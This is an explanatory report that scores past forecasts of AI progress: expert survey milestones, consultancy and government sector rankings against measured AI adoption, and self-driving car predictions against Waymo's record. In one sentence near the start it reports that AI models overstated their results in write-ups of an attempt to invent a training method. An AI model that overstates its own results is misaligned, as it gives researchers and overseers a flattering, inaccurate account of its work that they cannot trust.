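Respondents expected AI research to be automated last of the four occupations, and nobody has fully automated it. But AI already does parts of it well. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 5.5 design experiments and draw conclusions on eight open-ended research tasks while a fixed coding agent ran the experiments. The model used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt on each task, from a pool of 24 experts. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that models usually match or beat skilled humans on its coding and optimisation tasks.

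AI does much worse when it has to produce a new finding from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Epoch AI, October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. One achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and the other 2 percent, and the models' write-ups overstated the results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both answers.

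On this evidence, AI cannot yet fully automate the job of AI researcher. Nor can it meet a narrower milestone from the 2023 survey, which is to run a machine-learning study and write it up well enough for a leading conference. Grace and colleagues report a forecast of 19 years for that milestone, or 2042. It is too early to call either forecast wrong. Still, the experts in *TasteVal* were already losing to a model at choosing experiments, which sounds like the part of the job that requires judgement. That was forty years before the earlier of the two median forecasts for the whole job.

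### Robots and games were late

Physical tasks have taken longer than the respondents expected, although the evidence is thinner. Laundry is the clearest case. The respondents expected a robot to fold it by about the start of 2022, but Levermore ruled in February 2023 that none had done so. A video of a robot folding shirts is not enough to change the ruling, because the milestone also requires the robot to work as fast as a shop employee. Even if a robot had met the standard the day after the ruling, laundry would have come at most four years before publishable theorems, rather than the roughly 38 years the respondents expected.

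The other robot milestones, assembling any LEGO set and beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres on two legs, were forecast for after 2023, so the failure to meet them by then does not count against the forecasts. The truck-driving forecast, for 2027, is better judged with the wider record of self-driving vehicles. Respondents to the 2023 survey did expect slow progress on one manual task. They estimated that it would take 17 years before a robot could install the electrical wiring in a new house, compared with about five before AI could build a website that takes payments.

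Several game milestones were late because they required AI to learn from little experience, which is hard. Examples include beating novices at half of Atari's games after 20 minutes of play, and beating the best Go players after only as many games as a human plays in a career. Others may have been late because researchers lost interest. Readers suggested to Levermore that a laboratory could probably win at Angry Birds if it tried, and he agreed that a lack of serious attempts mostly explained the miss. He guessed that leading laboratories, had they tried, would have had a 40 to 50 percent chance of meeting two of four overdue or hard tasks by then: Angry Birds, the Atari task, laundry and low-experience Go.

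Whether AI could play games in general was still uncertain long after chatbots could write essays. In *hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster gave about an 80 percent chance that by the end of that year AI could, without special training, play Pokémon or a similarly difficult game as well as a typical ten-year-old. For a comparable task, playing a randomly chosen game like a novice after ten minutes' practice, the 2016 respondents had predicted that AI would reach an even chance of success between 2026 and 2028.

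### The puzzle of the 2022 survey

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* repeated the questions, and 738 researchers from the same two conferences replied between 12 June and 3 August 2022. They had six more years of evidence about AI than the first group, so their forecasts should have been better.

The 2022 respondents did much worse. Alexander found that nine milestones arrived before their median dates and none arrived on time or late. For eight of the nine, the respondents had given less than a 10 percent chance of success so soon. Some milestones had already been reached before the survey. A program called Pluribus had beaten top professionals at poker in 2019, but the 2022 group expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

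Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future could not have the answer "already done", and so interpreted it as asking for something harder. But that cannot explain their forecasts for milestones that AI met just after the survey closed. ChatGPT came out about three months later, and Alexander's judges ruled that it met five more milestones, which respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. For example, they had expected it to take ten years for AI to give good answers to factual questions that have no settled answer, such as what causes the demographic transition.

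Part of this comparison is unfair to the 2022 group. Hardly any milestone could have arrived late within months of the survey, so a score of nine to nil is weak evidence about whether the respondents were too cautious in general. The five ChatGPT milestones are also closer to one surprise than to five, because a single product met them all at once. The respondents also predicted the order of the milestones badly, which is more telling. Alexander puts the correlation between the tasks they expected soonest and the tasks that AI did at 0.1 to 0.2. They again put Angry Birds at the top of their list.

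Alexander suspects that many respondents gave whatever delay sounded right for a task that seems easy, moderately hard or very hard, instead of forecasting from knowledge of the technology. The same delays sound right in any year, so if everyone had answered this way, every date would have moved six years later between the surveys. If the respondents had held firm views, the dates would have stayed the same, apart from changes due to real news. The median date moved three years later, halfway between the two. The pooled forecasts also drifted later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the 2025 journal version of the later surveys, compares 18 tasks with 2016 and finds that 15 had moved later and 3 earlier, after the fastest progress in the field's history.

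This makes it likely that luck played a large part in the 2016 result. Researchers gave much the same answer for moderately hard language tasks in 2016 and 2022, "five to ten years", which was a good forecast in 2016 but a bad one in 2022. The flat forecast also suggests luck, since it matched the respondents' score without distinguishing between tasks.

But three median dates moved sharply earlier between the surveys, all for intellectual tasks that the 2016 group had expected to take decades. The date for a bestselling novel moved from 2046 to 2032, for publishable theorems from 2066 to 2037, and for the Putnam competition from 2051 to 2027. The new Putnam date was only about two years too late, so the 2022 respondents had corrected most of the 2016 group's worst mistake, even though they had overlooked a poker victory from three years before their survey.

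## Scoring the sector rankings of consultancies and official bodies

The surveyed researchers put dates on single tasks, but investors and governments mostly wanted forecasts for whole industries. Four widely read reports from 2016 to 2018 tried to provide them. The consultancies McKinsey and PwC both ranked industries by how much of their work machines could eventually do, and both rankings are nearly the reverse of a ranking by actual AI use in 2026. PwC also published a timetable, which was much more accurate. The World Economic Forum correctly predicted which kind of job would decline but expected the decline too soon, and a panel convened by Stanford University made few claims specific enough to score.

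### How each report got its numbers

*A Future That Works*, published by the McKinsey Global Institute in January 2017, divided about 800 occupations into some 2,000 activities, judged which ones existing technology could perform, and ranked industries by the share of working time those activities took. It estimated that technology could automate 81 percent of the time spent on physical work in predictable settings and 69 percent of the time spent processing data, but only 18 percent of the time spent applying expertise. In the United States, hotels and restaurants ranked first at 73 percent and education ranked last at 27 percent. The ranking has no deadline because it measures what already demonstrated technology could do. McKinsey estimated adoption separately, and expected that by about 2055, give or take 20 years, machines would do half of the work people did in 2017.

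PwC's 2018 report *Will robots really steal our jobs?* started from the Oxford workshop's hand labels. Like Arntz and colleagues, PwC linked the labels to a survey of workers' tasks. It then refined their model and applied it to over 200,000 workers in 29 countries. To add dates, it varied the labels across scenarios and used results from a model of the whole economy. It estimated that about 3 percent of jobs would be at high risk of automation by the early 2020s, 20 percent by the late 2020s and 30 percent by the mid-2030s. In the first wave, software would take over simple calculations and the analysis of structured data, mainly in finance. The second wave would bring help with clerical work and robots in warehouses, and the third, driverless vehicles and machines for physical work in unpredictable places. PwC warned against reading the results as precise estimates for particular years.

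The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs* (2016) forecast how employment would change between 2015 and 2020. The Forum asked personnel chiefs and other executives at 371 companies what changes they expected in various kinds of work, then applied their percentages to the workforces of 15 countries and regions. It predicted that 7.1 million jobs would be lost and 2 million gained, with two-thirds of the losses in office and administrative work.

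*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016), published by Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), relied on discussion among seventeen experts rather than a model. The panel considered what AI might do in a typical North American city by 2030. It chose eight areas of life where it thought AI had, or would have, the greatest impact, but did not rank them.

| Report | What it estimated | Highest or first | Lowest or last | Deadline | Kind of forecast |
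|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Share of working time that machines could take over | Hotels and restaurants, 73% | Education, 27% | None for the ranking | Capability |
| PwC | Share of jobs at high risk, in three waves | Finance in the first wave, 8%; transport by the third, 52% | Education, 8% by the third wave | Early 2020s, late 2020s, mid-2030s | Capability, with a rough deployment timetable |
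| World Economic Forum | Change in jobs by kind of work | Office work, down 4.8 million | Business and financial work, up 0.5 million | 2020 | Job-effect |
| AI100 | Likely uses in eight areas of city life | Self-driving transport, "soon" | No order given | 2030 | Mostly deployment |

### Which sectors use AI

The best regular source on AI use by sector is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks businesses whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. In the autumn of 2023, 3.8 percent said they had, according to the Census Bureau's *Only 3.8% of Businesses Use AI to Produce Goods and Services* (2023). In the information sector, which includes publishers, broadcasters and software companies, the figure was 13.8 percent. In late September and early October 2026 the overall figure was 24.6 percent, according to Census data in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI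 use, every two weeks*. Among computing and publishing firms it was above 60 percent, as Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026).

Some of this growth comes from a change in the question. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, which excluded, for example, a builder who used a chatbot to write advertisements. It then began asking about any business function. The measured rate was 10 percent in September and 17.3 percent after the change, according to EIG, a Washington think tank. The two series therefore don't form a continuous trend, but the change matters less for comparing sectors at one date.

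Estimates of overall AI use depend heavily on who is surveyed and how the answers are weighted. In September 2026 more than half of businesses paid for an AI product, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). In McKinsey's 2026 survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular use somewhere in their organisations. Over a third of those respondents worked for organisations with revenue above a billion dollars, as Benaich notes in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026). The Census survey counts each business equally, whatever its size. Weighting its answers by employment raised the rate for early 2026 from under 20 percent to 32 percent, according to Distribution Strategy's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). A forecast that "most companies" would use AI by 2026 could therefore be scored as right or wrong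 depending on the survey chosen.

The order of sectors seems more stable. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* summarises the national Census results for November 2025 to February 2026. Information, professional services, education and finance led by a wide margin. Manufacturing was in the lower half, and agriculture, transport and construction lagged. The pattern looks similar in Europe. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, found that 13.5 percent of firms with at least ten workers used AI in 2024. The share was nearly 49 percent in information and communication, about 31 percent in professional services and 6 percent in construction. The survey leaves out banks, schools and hospitals, so we cannot use it to confirm the American results for those sectors.

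### McKinsey's ranking against actual use

The next table compares McKinsey's and PwC's rankings with the Census results for eight sectors. Sectors in the same group in the Census summary share an average rank, so the four leaders each get 2.5. Health care comes fifth because its rate was only slightly above the national average.

| Sector | McKinsey's share of work time | McKinsey's rank | PwC's rank by the mid-2030s | PwC's rank in the first wave | Rank by AI use |
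|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport | About 60% | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Manufacturing | About 60% | 1.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Construction | 47% | 3 | 3 | 6 | 7.5 |
| Finance and insurance | 43% | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Health care | 36% | 5.5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Information | 36% | 5.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Professional services | 35% | 7 | 6 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Education | 27% | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2.5 |

To get the rank correlation with ties, first subtract the average rank, 4.5, from every entry. For transport this gives −3 in McKinsey's column and +3 in the column for AI use, and the product is −9. The eight products add up to −30.5. The squares of McKinsey's differences add up to 41 and those for AI use to 36.5, so

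ρ = −30.5 / √(41 × 36.5) = −0.79

where −1 would be an exact reversal. A random order would come out this far reversed only once or twice in a hundred tries. Putting the four leading sectors in the order in which the North Carolina summary lists them hardly changes the result.

The table leaves out two sectors that McKinsey ranked highly. It omits agriculture because the Census survey covers only nonfarm employers, and hotels and restaurants because the North Carolina summary does not place them in either group. If both sectors turned out to be heavy users of AI, McKinsey's score would improve but would still not be good.

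The correlation shows that investors who read McKinsey's list as the order in which AI would reach industries were badly misled, but it does not show that McKinsey was wrong about what machines could do. McKinsey's percentages cover robots and ordinary software as well as AI, so a bottling plant full of robots may be highly automated and still be recorded by the Census Bureau as using no AI. A restaurant may also keep its cooks because they cost less than machines that could do most of the kitchen work. The Census question can overstate AI's role, since a law firm that drafts one newsletter with a chatbot counts as a user.

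AI use is also a poor guide to what happened to jobs, because even in the sectors that use AI most, most employers do not yet report gaining or losing jobs because of it. From November 2025 to February 2026, the Census Bureau asked firms how AI had affected their employment over the previous six months. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 2.3 percent said it had increased, 2.0 percent said it had decreased, and the rest reported no change. In every sector except information, at least 92 percent reported no change. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected employment at their firms over the past three years.

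### PwC's timetable did better than its totals

PwC's ranking for the mid-2030s scores −0.70, almost as bad as McKinsey's. Its ranking for the first wave, from the same report and model, scores +0.71. PwC expected this wave to affect finance most, along with information and professional services, so the table ranks those three first and ties the other five.

Which sectors are in the first wave depends on what AI needs in order to work there. Banks and software companies already do their work on computers, so a new program can start on it at once. A haulage company also needs a vehicle that can drive itself. PwC saw that transport could eventually have the most automatable work and still change late. Of the four reports, PwC's has the best claim to have put industries in the right order.

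That claim is modest, because anyone who had guessed in 2018 that the three most computerised office industries would go first, in no particular order, would have scored 0.73. PwC's modelling therefore added nothing to a sensible guess, at least for these eight sectors. The date used here also favours PwC, which expected the first wave to peak by the early 2020s, when under 4 percent of US firms reported using AI.

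PwC was also partly right for the wrong reason. It expected manual calculations and basic use of software packages to be automated early, and jobs heavy in reading and writing to be hard to automate. It ranked education last because workers there spend about twice as much of their time on literacy tasks as the average worker. Chatbots turned out to be good at those tasks. Schools use AI heavily, but this doesn't mean that teachers are being replaced. PwC's low figure for education may therefore still hold as a forecast about jobs, though it was a poor guide to where people would find AI useful.

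The other two waves are not due yet. The transport forecast runs to the mid-2030s, so the fact that few haulage firms use AI in 2026 does not show that it was wrong.

### The World Economic Forum's deadline of 2020

The Forum's forecast is the only one of the four whose deadline has clearly passed. Its headline figure, a net loss of 5.1 million jobs, covers only part of the workforce. The 15 economies had 1.86 billion workers, but the Forum had no comparable occupational data for the 770 million in China. Its chart of the remaining workforce adds up to about 1.08 billion people in 19 kinds of work, and the headline figure includes losses and gains in only 12 of those. The other seven, which include farming, hospitality, transport and personal care, employed 52 percent of the workers. The forecast was therefore for a 1 percent fall in jobs across slightly less than half the workforce outside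 China.

The Forum predicted that office jobs would fall by 4.91 percent between 2015 and 2020, or about 1 percent a year, although it described them as at risk of being "decimated". Its table gives the figure under the heading "Compound growth rate, 2015-2020", which readers could easily take as an annual rate. An annual decline of that size would remove 22 percent of office jobs over five years. But 4.91 percent of the 96.9 million office workers is 4.76 million, which is the loss the Forum reported, so the figure must cover the whole period.

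Scoring the forecast on 2020 itself would credit the Forum with job losses caused by the pandemic. The International Labour Organization estimated that 114 million fewer people were in work in 2020 than in 2019, over twenty times the net loss the Forum predicted. About four-fifths of the predicted change should have happened by the end of 2019. Instead, the share of Americans aged 25 to 54 in work reached a 20-year high just before the pandemic, and employment had risen in all 21 countries of the OECD study. These figures make the Forum's prediction of a shrinking job market look wrong, but they don't strictly refute it, because growth in the seven missing kinds of work could hide a loss in the other twelve.

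The Forum was better at predicting which jobs would fare worst. It correctly identified office work, but was several years early. In the United States, routine office and sales work was still growing slightly up to 2018, though much more slowly than other work, and office employment fell after 2023. The Forum also expected computing work to grow fastest in percentage terms, which was a good but safe prediction for the period.

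Its ranking of industries was less impressive. The companies surveyed expected employment to grow in eight of nine industries and to shrink slightly in health care, partly because of telemedicine. But US health care added jobs every year until the pandemic.

The executives were right about AI. Only 7 percent named it among the top forces changing their industry, and the Forum concluded that it would not be advanced enough by 2020 to have a widespread effect on employment. The companies attributed the job losses they expected to a mixture of mobile internet, data analysis, climate change and political instability, so even if the office jobs had disappeared on time, this would not have been a successful forecast about AI.

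### Stanford's eight areas

The Stanford panel covered transport, home robots, health care, education, poor communities, public safety, employment and entertainment. Software, banking and law had no chapters of their own because the organisers had chosen to study life in a city. The report therefore contains little about the sectors that now use AI most.

In its boldest forecast, the panel wrote that self-driving vehicles "will soon be commonplace", and the summary of the report on AI100's website adds that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete. The panel set 2030 as its horizon, so a scorer can wait until then and check whether self-driving vehicles are commonplace in a typical North American city. The panel mentioned a prediction of wide adoption by 2020 without endorsing it. Robotaxis already run in some cities, but that falls well short of the new "urban organization"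 the panel described.

AI100's views on work have held up better, partly because they were cautious. Its *Employment and Workplace* chapter predicted that AI would replace tasks rather than whole jobs in the near term, spread gradually, and move into professional services. The Census results fit all three predictions. But the chapter's list of people who might be affected ran "from radiologists to truck drivers to gardeners", which is too broad to rank sectors.

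One of the panel's assumptions turned out to be wrong. The panel wrote that AI systems were specialised and that every application needed years of research and careful construction. On that view, progress in driving was separate from progress in teaching, so it made sense to give each area its own forecast. But the same chatbot can help a teacher, a lawyer and a programmer, so many office industries adopted chatbots at about the same time.

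### "We only described potential"

The consultancies can answer most of these criticisms. PwC wrote that its estimates were "based primarily on the technical feasibility of automation" and that law, cost and politics could slow the process. McKinsey likewise separated what technology could do from what companies would do with it. This is a good defence of McKinsey's ranking, which described technical capability in 2017, whereas the Census survey measures companies' use of AI.

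The defence also makes the rankings less useful. A list that doesn't predict which sector will change first is little help to a company deciding when to act, yet PwC told businesses that many of them would need to start investing now for later waves. Potential also changes, and the original ranking was out of date within about six years even as a description of potential. In 2023 McKinsey raised its estimate of the working time that machines could take over from about half to between 60 and 70 percent, mainly because generative AI could handle more of the work that requires expertise.

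Firms that sell advice gain when clients feel they must prepare for AI. PwC's report ends with the name of the partner to contact about its AI services. Adecco, ManpowerGroup and Mercer, which sell staffing services or advice on staffing, supported the World Economic Forum's survey, and the Forum urged companies in its report to retrain their workers. Academic panels have interests too. One member of Stanford's panel came from X, the Alphabet laboratory that was developing self-driving cars at the time.

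These interests may explain the urgent tone, but they don't explain well why the forecasts put sectors in the wrong order. A consultancy can sell advice to banks as easily as to carmakers, so it had no obvious reason to put the wrong one first. The numbers were not especially alarming either, since PwC expected new jobs to make up for most of the losses. The errors more likely came from the forecasters' starting assumptions. PwC inherited the Oxford workshop's view that most professional work was safe, and McKinsey, which built its own ratings, also thought expertise would be hard to automate. The two could therefore agree on an order, despite using different methods, without either having tested that assumption.

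## Scoring the forecasts for self-driving cars and trucks

Most rankings from the mid-2010s put transport among the first sectors AI would transform, and the companies building self-driving cars also predicted the years in which they would arrive. By late 2026 nearly all of those years had passed. Driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in 14 American cities, so the companies were right that the technology could work. But it arrived about three years later than Ford had promised, and it has spread far more slowly than Lyft predicted. The forecasts about drivers' jobs are harder to score, partly because journalists added deadlines that the economists had not given.

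### Promises with a year attached

On 16 August 2016, Ford said it would have a car with no steering wheel or pedals on the road within five years, first for ride-hailing and later for private buyers (Durbin, 2016, *Ford says it will have a fully autonomous car by 2021*). In its press release, reprinted by Electrek (2016), Ford promised a "high-volume" vehicle at level 4 on the industry's scale of automation. A level 4 car needs no human to take over but, unlike a level 5 car, may be limited to a certain area or to good weather.

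The ride-hailing company Lyft was bolder. Its co-founder John Zimmer wrote in a 2016 essay that self-driving cars would provide most Lyft rides within five years (Zimmer, *Lyft Co-Founder*). Castor, also of Lyft, repeated this forecast in slides for a university audience and predicted that by 2025 there would be a billion electric driverless rides a year and private car ownership would "all but end" in major US cities.

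Elon Musk told reporters in October 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 and then park, according to Business Insider's *Elon Musk* (2016). Tesla later moved the trip to the first half of 2018 because the software wasn't ready, as Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Tesla to Launch Cross-Country Road Trip in Self Driving Car* reports. In April 2019 Musk promised a million driverless Tesla taxis by the end of 2020, but there were none by then.

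Tesla, Lyft and Ford all missed their forecast dates. Tesla's prediction of a cross-country trip was a capability forecast, since one successful drive would have fulfilled it. Lyft's was a deployment forecast. Ford's was both, because "high-volume" requires a factory and customers as well as a working car.

These forecasts were typical. In 2017 Rodney Brooks copied a list of such predictions from a website that collected them. Most of the deadlines had not yet passed, so he could not have chosen those predictions because they failed. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01*, Brooks (2022) found that 17 of the 23 predictions had come due and none had come true. His 2026 version lists twenty, of which eighteen had come due, again with no successes. If each is treated as a 90 percent forecast, the eighteen have a Brier score of 0.81, far worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50 percent.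 However, Brooks is a strict judge, and because the eighteen failures share a cause, they count as far fewer than eighteen separate mistakes.

### How the job forecasts acquired deadlines

The White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (December 2016) estimated that self-driving vehicles might threaten or substantially alter 2.2 to 3.1 million US jobs. Its economists multiplied the number of jobs in each of six groups of drivers by the share they thought the technology could affect. The share was 80 to 100 percent for the 1,678,280 heavy-truck drivers, which gives 1.34 to 1.68 million jobs, more than half of the total. It was 30 to 40 percent for school bus drivers, because someone would still have to supervise the children.

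The estimate left out new jobs, and the economists warned that the changes might take "years or decades". Because the estimate has no date and counts jobs that survive in a different form, it cannot be scored as a forecast of job losses. But The Journalist's Resource said self-driving vehicles would replace two to three million drivers over the next 15 years.

Secondary sources also misstated a 2017 estimate by Goldman Sachs. According to FreightWaves' *Beyond the headlines*, the bank's economists expected job losses among truck, bus and taxi drivers to peak at about 300,000 a year roughly 25 years later, in the early 2040s. 24/7 Wall St.'s *How Many Jobs Will Self-Driving Trucks Eliminate?* (2017) placed the losses in "the next decade or so". The table heading in the Economic Policy Institute's *Goldman Sachs economists predict that trucking will shed about 300,000 jobs* kept the 25 years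 but attributed all the losses to trucking and presented the peak rate as the starting rate.

Some forecasters did expect change soon. The International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental body, considered several scenarios for the uptake of driverless trucks and, according to FreightWaves, warned that the trucks could eliminate 70 percent of truck-driving jobs by 2030. This seemed less far-fetched after October 2016, when a self-driving truck hauled about 52,000 cans of beer 120 miles down a Colorado interstate, a trip described in the Richmond Fed's *Robots for the Long Haul* (2017). In *Driverless*, the sociologist Steve Viscelli looked more closely at which trucking jobs suited the technology and estimated that up to 294,000 long-distance drivers were at risk, less than a quarter of the White House's lowest figure for heavy trucks.

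### A sceptic's dates

On 1 January 2018, Brooks made his own predictions, with dates attached, to counter what he saw as hype. The table lists his main predictions about driverless taxis in the United States. The last two columns differ in whether a car still counts as driverless if it sometimes needs help from a person in an office.

| Event | Brooks's date | What happened | Verdict if remote help is allowed | Verdict if it is not |
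|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi service in one major city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | Not before 2021 | Waymo ran a tiny service in Chandler, Arizona, from 2019 | Right, unless Chandler counts as a major city | Right |
| Services in 10 major cities | Not before 2025 | 5 cities at the end of 2025, 14 by September 2026 | Right | Right |
| Service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in part of a major city | Not before 2032 | Something very similar in San Francisco in 2024 | Wrong by 8 years | Still open |
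| Services in 50 of the 100 biggest cities | Not before 2028 | 14 cities | Probably right | Probably right |

Brooks's record is much better than the companies', but "not before" forecasts are easier to get right, since anyone who dated everything to 2100 would have a perfect record so far. Brooks picked dates close enough to risk being wrong. He also marked himself down where he was right on a technicality. He had said that no freeway would have a lane reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and none did, but only because nobody was trying to build one. He thinks that such lanes and garages where cars park themselves were both achievable within a few years, but that companies turned away from them to pursue full self-driving.

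The dispute is about the third row. Brooks concedes that Waymo's San Francisco service looks like what he said would take until 2032, but he refuses to count it because people in a control centre help the cars when they get stuck. His 2018 prediction doesn't mention remote help, so this may look like changing the criteria afterwards, but he spelled out the condition in January 2019, before there was any service to exclude. Promoters of self-driving cars had also generally implied that nobody would be involved.

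How much this matters depends on how often the cars need help. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that people believed it was every few miles. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) analyses figures that California's regulator has published since then. Waymo's cars there made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, or about one every 200 miles and four per hundred rides. The count may miss questions that someone answers while the car keeps moving. Even so, the car does the driving most of the time, just as a taxi driver who phoned the office once every 25 rides would still be doing the driving. The service should therefore count as driverless for a forecast about use or jobs.

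Brooks's other objection is stronger. His prediction required arbitrary pick-up and drop-off points, "what Uber, Lyft, and conventional taxi services can do", and he notes that Waymo is less flexible than human drivers about where it stops. He took two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 and complains that the car selects where to pick him up and rarely stops at his house. Under that wording, the forecast could remain open even if the cars never received human help.

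### Where driverless taxis stood in late 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, dominates the American market. It opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa at the start of September, bringing its total to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*. Waymo at first admitted new riders gradually, then ended the wait in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa on 14 October (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

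Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) gives Bloomberg's estimates of over 1,200 cars around San Francisco, over 900 in Los Angeles and over 500 in Phoenix, with smaller fleets elsewhere. The city minimums add up to about 3,600, plus a few dozen cars in each of the newest cities. An August 2025 estimate was 1,836, so the fleet roughly doubled in a year.

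Ridership in California, where most of these cars operate, has grown more slowly. Waymo gave a record 1.53 million driverless rides there in September 2026, 50 percent more than a year earlier, but Hubbard estimates that the weekly rate was only 8 percent above its April peak. At September's rate, Waymo would give about 18 million rides a year in California, while Lyft's forecast of a billion a year by 2025 was more than fifty times as many.

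The other companies are far behind or have left the business. Cruise, owned by General Motors, was the first to run a regular driverless service in the centre of a major city. In 2023 one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had just hit. General Motors suspended the service that year and closed the company in December 2024. Lyft sold its self-driving division to Toyota in 2021, the year its driverless cars were supposed to provide most of its rides, and Ford shut its self-driving venture, Argo AI, in 2022. Amazon's Zoox runs cars without steering wheels in small parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco. At the end of 2025 Tesla's taxis in Austin still carried an employee to supervise rides with paying customers.

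### How many miles it takes to prove a car is safe

Fatal crashes are so rare that even a very safe car needs an enormous mileage to prove it. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, and Brooks puts annual road deaths at about 35,000. The human rate, r, is therefore about 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. If a driverless car were exactly as dangerous, the chance of it covering n miles without a death would be e^(−rn). To be 95 percent confident that the car is safer, a company has to drive far enough for that chance to fall to 5 percent:

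n = ln(20) / r = 3.0 / 0.000000011 ≈ 272 million miles

A test fleet of 500 cars, each averaging 20 miles an hour for 12 hours a day, covers 44 million miles a year and would need just over six years. If Ford had started such a fleet on the day of its announcement, the test would have finished in late 2022, after the company's deadline. Any major software change in the meantime would also have made it unclear whether the early miles still counted.

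That calculation assumes no deaths at all. Each death raises the mileage required:

| Deaths | Miles needed for 95 percent confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 272 million |
| 1 | 431 million |
| 2 | 572 million |
| 3 | 705 million |

Small improvements are much harder to prove. Suppose self-driving cars cause 20 percent fewer deaths per mile than human drivers. Over a distance in which human drivers would cause D deaths, the cars would cause 0.8D on average, with a standard deviation of about √(0.8D). The difference of 0.2D has to exceed 1.645 standard deviations, which requires D to be about 54 and the distance to be about 4.9 billion miles. Even over that distance, the test would detect the improvement only about half the time.

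Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a driver by September 2026, according to Loupia's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* (2026). El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that the company adds about 50 million miles every quarter. Its total has only just reached the smallest mileage in the table, and at that pace Waymo would need more than twenty years to prove a 20 percent improvement. The national death rate is an imperfect benchmark because it includes fast rural roads where robotaxis do not go.

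Less serious crashes are common enough to allow a comparison sooner. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers (TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026)). Over that distance, Waymo had about 64 crashes and human drivers would have had about 203, a difference far too large to be due to chance. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) singles out Austin as the exception to this pattern.

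Waymo's own figures are more favorable. It calculates that its cars have had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82 percent reduction (Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026)). For serious crashes, it reports a 95 percent reduction (Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026)). These percentages depend on which human drivers and roads Waymo picks for comparison, but the independent study's results also favor Waymo.

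Raw crash counts can mislead. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as its fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell and most crashes were minor. California's regulator recorded 201 collisions in the third quarter, or 6.0 per million miles. That is far above the institute's 1.28, but the regulator counts even slight contact.

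### Why the cars came late

Proving safety takes years, but companies first had to build a car that could handle situations its engineers had not foreseen. Brooks describes a Waymo that tried three times to squeeze past a delivery truck outside his house while its driver was unloading a long pallet. Brooks stood in the Waymo's way each time. A human driver would have seen at once that the truck wasn't going to move, and would have turned around. Each such situation is rare, but a taxi fleet runs into one or another all the time.

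The companies use remote staff to handle such cases, but the staff can become overloaded. On 20 December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco put out traffic lights across much of the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff. This had worked well enough when cars needed help one at a time. That day they passed more than 7,000 dark signals, and many requests came at once and piled up. Stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

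The need for help has not fallen lately with experience, either. The rate in California was 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in both the second and third quarters of 2026, so the work grows with the distance driven. Waymo also pays gig workers around $20 for tasks such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A human taxi driver does all this for no extra pay and often supplies the car, whereas Waymo must buy, equip, clean and charge each of its cars. In the third quarter, 47.9 percent of its California miles had no passenger aboard, so the fares from each mile with a passenger had to cover nearly two miles of driving. Removing the driver's wage therefore saves less than the forecasters of 2016 expected.

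Self-driving services also expand one area at a time. A person who can drive in Phoenix can drive in Nashville the same afternoon, but Waymo sends cars with human drivers around a new area before it removes the drivers. It can now do this quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the expansion took place within a week. Companies also need permission to expand. California's regulator approved operations across 18 counties only in mid-August 2026, and at the end of 2025 Tesla seemed unable to get permits in several cities where it had promised a service.

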